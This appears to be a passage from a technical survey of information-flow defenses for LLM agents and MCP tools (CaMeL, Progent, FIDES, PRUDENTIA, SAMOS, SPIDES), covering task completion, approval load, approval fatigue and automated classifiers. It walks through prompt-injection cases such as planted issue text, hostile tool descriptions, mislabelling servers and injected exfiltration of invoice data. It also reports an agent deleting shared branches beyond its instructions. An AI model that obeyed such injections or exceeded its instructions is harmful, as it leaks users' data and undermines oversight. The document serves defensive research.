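Progent's advantage over CaMeL is that the agent can read data before deciding what to do next. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, it can read the list and request permission for the tools it needs. Progent also requires no changes inside the agent.

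Progent's rules cannot distinguish Bob's real address from one that an attacker supplied. If the first rules allow only reading email, they must be expanded before the agent can send the document, and the person approving the change has to notice the wrong address. If the first rules allow email to anyone, a deceived model could propose allowing email only to the attacker. Because that change restricts the rules, the system would apply it without asking for approval under the published design. Progent also does not track what goes into an allowed message, so it could let an agent copy a password into a report that the user requested.

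### Programs written before the data is known

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. A CaMeL program cannot add a step when a result shows that it needs one. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program did not detect the substitution and continued. The planner also needs a description of what each tool's results will look like, which the researchers had to add to the tool descriptions.

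Planning ahead is much harder for agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that the average program had about 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, compared with 213 lines and 40 branches on these tasks. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models achieved without the restriction.

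Those tests also left out CaMeL's policies, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues' defense against branch steering, partly avoids this problem by checking the web requests that clicks produce. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks across four published benchmarks.

### Policies that someone has to write

Before CaMeL can check anything, someone has to decide what each tool may do and how to label its results. AgentDojo's four small settings required policies for 28 functions that change something and labels for the results of another 46. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent or duplicated policies that nobody reviews as a whole. They recommend shared rules written in a language designed for policies, with the strictest checks on actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

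Having a model write the rules saves work but can introduce new mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and warns that hostile tool results might loosen the rules. Progent's solver now prevents the rules from being loosened without approval, but it cannot check whether the original rules were too broad.

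Strict policies also block legitimate work, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. In RANDORI, Garby and colleagues' own agent, the planner can endorse particular untrusted values in its program before reading any real data. With its checks always on, RANDORI completed 64.6% to 75% of the banking runs, depending on the model. Only 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both on the task of paying a bill from a file. The planner had endorsed the file's contents, and the attacker had replaced them. Without endorsements, the agent blocked that attack but also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file.

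## Carrying labels across the connection protocol

Costa and colleagues could label every tool in their tests because they controlled the whole system. An office agent gets its data from servers run by several companies, and the host often can't work out the right labels by itself. A document server has a record of who may open a file, but only the host has a record of what else the agent has read. The server therefore has to send the label with the file, and MCP has no standard field for it.

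### Labels and policies inside MCP messages

In 2026, Microsoft and GitHub built a prototype that puts labels in "_meta", an MCP field for extra information about a message. The client attaches labels to each tool call, and the server attaches labels to the result. A server can base its labels on what the tool did while running, such as which outside sources it used.

A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. A part without its own label takes the label of whatever contains it, and an unlabelled container takes its label from its parts. Clients that do not recognize the labels ignore them, so a labelled server still works with those clients, but without the protection.

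A server can also advertise a policy for each tool in the tool list it sends to clients. In the prototype, the policies are short programs that return "allow", "deny" or "ask", written in Rego, an existing language for access rules. This division makes sense because the server's developer knows what a tool does with its arguments, while the client knows where those arguments came from.

The Teams channel policy from the sales figures example shows how the parts work together. Suppose an agent wants to post the launch date of a new product, which only Ann and Ben may know, in a channel that Cara also belongs to:

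1. The client sends the policy engine the proposed call. Its labels show that the context is untrusted and that the message has the readers {Ann, Ben}.
2. The policy would allow the call if the context were trusted. It isn't, so the policy goes on to the next test.
3. The policy uses one of the Teams server's own tools to look up the channel's members, who are {Ann, Ben, Cara}. Policies may call only read-only tools for such lookups, so the check itself changes nothing.
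4. It subtracts the permitted readers from the members: {Ann, Ben, Cara} − {Ann, Ben} = {Cara}.
5. If nobody were left, the call would run. Because Cara is left, the client asks the user and identifies Cara as the person who would gain access.

A fixed label on the channel could not do this, because people join and leave. But the policy checks only the current members, so someone who joins later may be able to scroll back and read the message.

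### Servers that supply no labels

Most MCP servers do not send labels. For these, Microsoft released an open-source gateway, a program that sits between the client and the servers and adds labels and policies to their messages. Someone has to set up each tool by describing the structure of its results, writing a function that works out their labels, and either writing a policy or choosing a built-in one. The gateway came with this setup for selected tools in Work IQ, Microsoft's set of servers for email, Teams and other office data.

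A client could avoid most of that work by inferring rules from tool annotations, the hints that servers already provide about their tools. A "closed-world" tool works within a fixed domain, such as a company's own records, while an "open-world" tool deals with outside parties, such as websites. Microsoft suggests these rules:

| Tool's annotations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read-only and closed-world | Always allow |
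| Read-only and open-world | Allow if every argument is public |
| Destructive | Ask the user |

The client can infer labels for results in a similar way. It assumes that anything in the arguments may appear in the result, and it marks results as untrusted if they come from open-world tools and as private if they come from tools that require a login.

These defaults have two weaknesses. First, a closed-world tool still sends its arguments to whoever runs the server. If an agent searches a supplier's catalogue for a secret product's parts, the supplier receives the search, and the first rule allows it. Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean outside the company or outside the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs. Second, a closed-world tool can return text written by strangers. A company's ticket database is closed-world, but anyone can file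 a ticket, so inferred labels could mark an attacker's ticket as trusted.

Under the standard, a tool without annotations counts as destructive and open-world. A client that strictly applied these defaults would ask the user about every call to such a tool. Many servers have no annotations, according to the maintainers, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

### What is available and what it covers

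The parts of the prototype are at different stages:

| Part | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Available, but off unless the user turns it on | One label for each tool result |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | Experimental | Policies for selected GitHub tools, and no other MCP servers |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Experimental, Python only | Any tool that the developer labels |
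| Labelling gateway | Open-source prototype | Selected Work IQ tools, and others after setup |

When Microsoft added the Agent Framework feature in May 2026, it warned that the software would treat unlabeled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft's current documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public, which helps against prompt injection. But results from unlabeled tools still count as public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary files, the permitted flow check will not stop the agent from posting the salaries.

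The framework's confidentiality labels have three levels: public, private and "user identity", which covers personal data and credentials. None of them specifies who may read the data, so they could not be used to distinguish Priya from Marco in the sales figures example.

### SAMOS and labels for whole tools

Labelling every piece of data takes a lot of work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes labelling the tools instead, in a system called SAMOS. A developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, each either high or low. One indicates whether the tool reads confidential data, and the other whether it writes to a confidential place. All calls pass through a gateway, which tracks the session's level and blocks calls that violate the policy.

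Ntousakis tested SAMOS on a version of the GitHub attack by Invariant Labs. The agent reads a public issue, so the gateway marks the session as low. When the planted text makes the agent request a private repository, the gateway blocks the request. Microsoft's labels would let the agent read the private repository but would block it from posting the data publicly. SAMOS keeps the private data out of the context, but its rule would also block an agent that a developer had only asked to compare a public bug report with private code.

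SAMOS has no integrity labels, so in this example "public" has to substitute for "untrusted". The two often coincide on GitHub, but a stranger's email in a mailbox is both confidential and untrusted, so this rule would not detect that the email might contain an injection.

Labels for whole tools also work poorly when one tool reads both public and private data, as GitHub's file-reading tool does. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report each file's level, which brings back labels on data, or the developer could split the tool into a public one and a private one. The thesis reports one case study and no measurements of ordinary tasks, so it is hard to tell how often the gateway would interfere with them.

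### What the July 2026 revision settled

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released a new version of the standard on July 28, 2026. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains no labels for where data came from or who may read it, and none of the reserved metadata names listed in *Overview* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is for such labels. Companies may define their own names, so the prototype's labels are still valid MCP. But the maintainers noted in March that off-the-shelf clients will not act on names they do not recognize.

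Some of the changes look related to data flow but do something narrower:

- **Credentials:** a client must not use credentials from one authorization server with another. Agentic AI Foundation describes this as keeping credentials from one trust context out of another. It does not stop an agent that has logged in to two services correctly from copying data between them.
- **Caching:** some results now carry a "public" or "private" mark, which says whether a shared cache may store them. The mark applies to lists of tools and to resources (files and other data that a server offers for reading), but not to the results of tool calls. It also doesn't name any readers.
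- **Routing:** each request sent over the web now names its tool in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without opening the message. The prototype's labels are inside the message, so a gateway that enforces them still has to open it.

In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the standard still only recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before a call, to avoid leaks.

The largest change removed sessions from the protocol. Each request is now independent, and a client may send requests from unrelated conversations over one connection. This is a problem for SAMOS, which starts a new session when a client connects. If its gateway treated a connection as a session, a public issue in one conversation could block access to a private file in another. To prevent this, the client would have to send its own identifier for each conversation. Microsoft's prototype should be less affected,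 because the client keeps the context's label and sends it with every call.

Servers that need to remember something between calls now return a handle, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes back later. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an injection could plant or read a handle, because it is ordinary text in the conversation. Under the standard, servers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. But on a server without logins, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the host should label it at least as strictly as the data it gives access to.

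SEP-1913, a proposal from staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would add standard labels for sensitive data, private data, outside content and the data's origin. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, the labels would apply to requests and results, including single items in a list of search results, and would persist as data moves through an agent's session. Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations, which can only recommend changes, lists SEP-1913 as a draft.

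### Who vouches for a label

A standard field would let a server send a label but wouldn't ensure that the label is true. Microsoft's guarantees depend on labels that an attacker cannot manipulate, and Ntousakis assumes that the tools behave correctly. A hostile server violates both conditions. It could mark an injection as trusted, or advertise a policy that allows every call to its own tool and then collect whatever the agent sends. In the Teams example, a dishonest server could leave Cara out of the list of members.

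MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host could apply the same principle to labels by letting servers add restrictions but not remove them. It would give each result the label

default for the server ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ label the server claims.

The host labels unknown servers untrusted by default, so if an unknown weather server marks its forecast as trusted, the join is still untrusted. The second term covers honest mistakes, such as a translation server that returns a confidential letter without its restriction. For policies, the host could require each call to pass both the host's rule and the server's. The drawback is that somebody still has to decide which servers should get a better default.

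Tool descriptions are harder to handle. The prototype labels calls and results, but not the descriptions that the model reads before its first call. A hostile description could contain instructions to read an internal file that the company labels trusted and send it to an outsider. The context would still be trusted, so a policy like the one for Teams would allow the message. The host could mark descriptions from unknown servers untrusted, but the agent would then start every session in an untrusted context and need approval for most consequential calls.

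A third party could vouch for the server. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* (2026) suggests that a curated registry could compare a server's annotations with its source code. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reviews proposals for signing tool definitions. A registry's review is better evidence of accuracy than a signature, but a server running on its owner's computers may not be running the code the registry reviewed.

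When a company runs the server itself, it can enforce some claims instead of trusting them. SAMOS lets a developer declare which network addresses, files and programs a tool needs, and Ntousakis proposes using these declarations to restrict the container the tool runs in. A calculator that declares no need for the network could then not send data out, even if its developer lied about what it does.

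Labels also do not follow data past the server, even when the server is honest. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors (ready-made links to outside services) in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service. If a policy allows the agent to send a document to one company, that company may therefore pass it on to its AI supplier, a transfer the client cannot observe.

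### Connectors that change after someone has labelled them

On July 21, 2026, a Russian news report, Antipov's *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (2026), said in its headline that about a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks. Its source, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, made a broader and weaker claim. The company followed 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 of them (37%) had changed in some way. Many of the changes had nothing to do with permissions, but most kinds can make an existing label or policy wrong:

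| Change | Number | Possible effect on labels and policies |
|---|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 tools | Nobody has labelled them |
| Rewritten descriptions | 1,127 descriptions | The model may use the tool with different data |
| Changed inputs | 664 tools | A policy may check the wrong argument |
| New instructions to the model | 283 connectors | Text that nobody reviewed enters the context |
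| New permissions requested | 86 permissions | Results may contain more private data |
| New server addresses | 50 connectors | Data may go to a different region |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 connectors | A source has also become a sink |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 tools | A rule that always allows the tool now allows changes |

Only 21 connectors, or 0.8%, went from read-only to having write access. The new permissions seem to have been concentrated in a few products, since PromptArmor's figures for Slack, Brex and Dropbox add up to 57 of the 86. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it has an interest in making the changes look alarming. But the individual examples are substantial. During the study, Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10.

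Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's December 1 release notes, Microsoft 365 Copilot's connectors to outside services, which used to be read-only, can now create, update and delete content. Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a tool. A company that had treated these connectors only as sources of data now has to write policies for them as sinks too.

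Labels assigned once are therefore likely to become outdated. If a company used 20 connectors that changed as often as those in the study, about seven would need review within six weeks. PromptArmor says users rarely get a notification or a new consent request. Under the July revision, a server's list of tools may change at any time, and a server that supports notifications "should" send them to clients that have subscribed. The list may also depend on the user's permissions, so an administrator may see different tools from an employee.

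A host could check for changes to a tool without waiting for a notification. When someone reviews the tool, the host could save a fingerprint of its description, inputs, annotations and policy, then compare that with the current version before each session. If anything had changed, the host could treat the tool's results as untrusted and private, and ask before each call, until someone reviewed the tool again. This comparison would have caught the hostile update in the WhatsApp demonstration.

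Fingerprints cannot detect a server that keeps the same description but starts doing something different with the data, as "postmark-mcp" did when it began copying emails to its developer. Tools that change after approval have also had little testing. Of the three MCP security benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compared, only one covers such changes, and only partly. None covers a server that gradually expands its powers.

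## What the restrictions cost in lost tasks and human approvals

A rule that blocks harmful tool calls will also block some useful ones. The agent then finds another way, asks a person for approval or fails the task. Most tests measure only failed tasks, so there is less evidence about how often agents have to ask for approval.

### Completed tasks with checks on and off

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that keeps one label for its whole context. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack:

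| Setting | Basic agent, checks off | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

No attack succeeded against either agent when the checks were on. AgentDojo scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them by hand because the benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful even when the policy engine has blocked the call.

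Under the same policies, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, and 16 points more when both ran on OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. With GPT-4o, FIDES did not have this advantage on the travel agency tasks. The policies let many of the travel tools run in an untrusted context if they reveal nothing to new readers, so the checks rarely blocked the basic agent.

With GPT-4o, FIDES with its checks on completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent without checks. FIDES was already 24 points behind with its checks off, so most of the loss did not come from the policies. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the agent fetched the list of channels anyway, which made its context untrusted. With o1, the gap with checks off was 6.3 points. The paper's introduction gives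 this smaller figure without naming the model.

Many of the remaining failures were intended, such as bank tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file. But the agent completed one task that should have failed. The user had asked it to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the descriptions, guessed that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

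### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the fair comparison for agents with enforced rules is an agent that needs approval for every consequential action, rather than an unprotected agent. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most consequential calls, so an ordinary agent's completion rate is measured as if someone had approved them all. The rate for an agent with enforced rules is usually measured without any approvals.

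They propose two measures. Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of calls in that run that need approval. For an ordinary agent, v counts every consequential call. For an agent with labels, it counts only the calls that fail a policy check. The first measure, which they call HITL load (for "human in the loop"), is the total number of approvals on completed tasks:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks the agent completed.

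The second is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task. For n tasks,

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with zero, one and three approvals, and fails the fourth after five. Its HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. Its TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%. Allowing more approvals does not raise the rate further.

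HITL load leaves out failed tasks because a person would probably stop approving calls once the agent was clearly making no progress. An agent can therefore get a low load by failing the tasks that need approvals. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8 and the basic agent 59.4, but FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent. Reading HITL load together with the completion rate is safer.

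### Telling the planner the rules

FIDES gives its planner no information about which calls the policy engine will block. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to provide it. In PRUDENTIA, each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner tracks the label of its own context, so it can search for a plan that violates no policy.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which reduces the ten approvals in the earlier to-do list example to one. It does not always ask. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link from an email. The agent planned only to display these and make no consequential calls afterwards, so it read the untrusted text and finished without asking for endorsement or any other approval.

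The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini and for GPT-5, the newest model in the tests:

| Design | o3-mini, completed without approvals | o3-mini, HITL load | GPT-5, completed without approvals | GPT-5, HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 24.3% | 48.2 | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 16.4 | 72.7% | 7.3 |

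With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals (72.3%), so by this measure the rules led to almost no lost tasks. When approvals were allowed, PRUDENTIA needed roughly one for every 11 tasks it completed, while the basic agent needed about three for every four.

The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES (42.5% versus 50.3%). HITL load weights all approvals equally, though finding one planted item in a list of ten probably takes more care than checking a single call.

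Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated copies of the code host GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. WASP pairs 21 attacker goals with two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Across four models, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model.

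This result is less impressive than it looks, because neither user task requires the agent to know what a stranger wrote. PRUDENTIA could therefore keep all the untrusted text hidden, and FIDES got similar results for the same reason.

### Results from later in 2026

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of browser tasks. Some of these researchers also worked on FIDES and PRUDENTIA. In their system, the operators of trusted websites mark which parts of a page outsiders wrote and who may read each part. The test used 28 linked websites, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and 22 of the tasks required moving data between sites.

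The researchers tested SPIDES with five frontier models, assuming that an attacker could choose a model's output once the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against a defense that asks the user before data moves between sites. With SPIDES, agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

Those results depend on correct markings, which the researchers supplied themselves. SPIDES treats unmarked content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so if a shop forgot to mark its customer reviews, a planted review could steer the agent.

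Blocked calls lead to fewer lost tasks if the agent can recover from them. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent a plan for continuing after a block. The system stopped all 720 attacks in its main test, and the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. On a second benchmark, completion with GPT-5.6 Luna fell to 35.0% without these plans, though no attacks succeeded.

The APPA researchers left out AgentDojo partly because frontier models already resist its fixed attacks without any defense, as GPT-5.5 did in the multi-CaMeL tests. The tests by Girrens and Wang have a similar problem, since only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without label checks. None succeeded with the checks, but the checks stopped about 53% of trials, usually because a plan used untrusted tool output where the policy required trusted data, and they reduced task completion by 24 percentage points.

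### Tokens, money and delay

Hiding data means extra calls to a quarantined model, and planning around the rules takes further steps. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the average cost of an AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, in US cents:

| Setting | Basic agent with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Travel agency | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Bank | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
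| Slack | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

PRUDENTIA cost about 4 to 10 times as much as the basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce this cost, and they expect that training a model on the rules would let them shorten PRUDENTIA's long instructions.

The researchers did not record running times but consider the number of steps a good guide to them. Using o4-mini, the basic agent took an average of 3.6 steps per office task, while PRUDENTIA took 7.3. On WASP, where the agent had nothing to reveal, the two took about the same number of steps.

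Browser tasks cost more to begin with. Zverev and colleagues report that a task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, roughly twice the $0.17 to $0.66 it cost without protection. Even an extra dollar is probably less than the cost of an employee's time spent on several approvals. The delay may matter more to someone waiting for an answer.

### Whether people approve the right calls

Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one. They acknowledge that frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, where people approve without looking.

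Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to promote its automated reviewer.

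A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or otherwise mishandling files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Better approval prompts help, but they take longer to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt shows nothing wrong.

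They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
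| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. These reviewers were probably more alert than most, since half of all requests were unsafe, but even with the best prompt they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The host could use labels to fill in such a prompt, because it has already tracked where the data came from and who would gain access to it. Having fewer prompts would also make the extra reading time matter less. At these speeds, the basic agent's 52 approvals with GPT-5 would take about 14 minutes using the short prompt, while PRUDENTIA's 7.3 would take about 4 minutes using the most informative one.

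Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people who see fewer prompts read each one more carefully. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money.

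People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. This group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, although the study did not test this. None of the actions came from an attacker, and some were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The sessions were also too short to show the decline that Anthropic found after 50 prompts.

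*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) builds fatigue into a simulated reviewer instead of assuming a perfect one. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful call is

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

where L is the average number of harmless requests per task and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same run. With k = 0, the basic agent's rate of approvals with GPT-5 gives a 70% chance of catching the first harmful call, and PRUDENTIA's gives 87%. The constants are assumptions, and they may be generous. However many harmless requests there are, h never falls below 27% when k is zero, which is about twice the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command.

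### Whether enforcement is worth its cost

Some developers have responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals to another model. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A classifier reviews risky calls and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the agent can then try another way. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers. In a separate test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in this mode.

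The classifier also blocks little legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. Some of the most widely used agents no longer need approval for everything, which weakens the argument for comparing enforced rules with an agent that does.

Enforced rules also miss mistakes that a classifier may catch. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. If the agent had read no untrusted text, the trusted action policy would allow the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues agree that information-flow control cannot replace approvals meant to catch a model's own errors. A company that needs those approvals would eliminate fewer approvals than the benchmark results suggest.

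A classifier can also be wrong, and an attacker can keep trying until it is. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Enforcement avoids this weakness because rewording a message does not change its label. Microsoft, whose researchers developed FIDES and PRUDENTIA, says that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and that security cannot depend on probabilistic defenses alone.

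Labels also record where data came from, which the classifier cannot always determine from its input. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the tool results so that injected text in them can't influence it. If an agent is about to send Bob's document to an address it found in an email, a label check can identify the source of the address but the classifier cannot.

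Whether the protection is worth its cost depends largely on how often attacks would succeed without it. Suppose a share *q* of tasks involves an attack, and a share *a* of those attacks succeeds without checks. If the checks make the agent fail an extra share *u* of tasks, they are worthwhile when

q × a × (loss from a successful attack) > u × (loss from a failed task).

In Girrens and Wang's tests, *a* was 0.42% and *u* was 24%. If one task in 1,000 involved an attack, the restrictions would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 57,000 times as much harm as a failed task. The theft of a customer database could be that harmful, but an attack on most office work would not be. If attackers adapted their wording and succeeded half the time, the ratio would fall to 480. It would fall further if a quick approval allowed most of the blocked tasks to finish.

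A company can also combine the two approaches. It could enforce labels on the few tools that send data out or move money, where a mistake would do the most harm, and have a classifier review the other calls.
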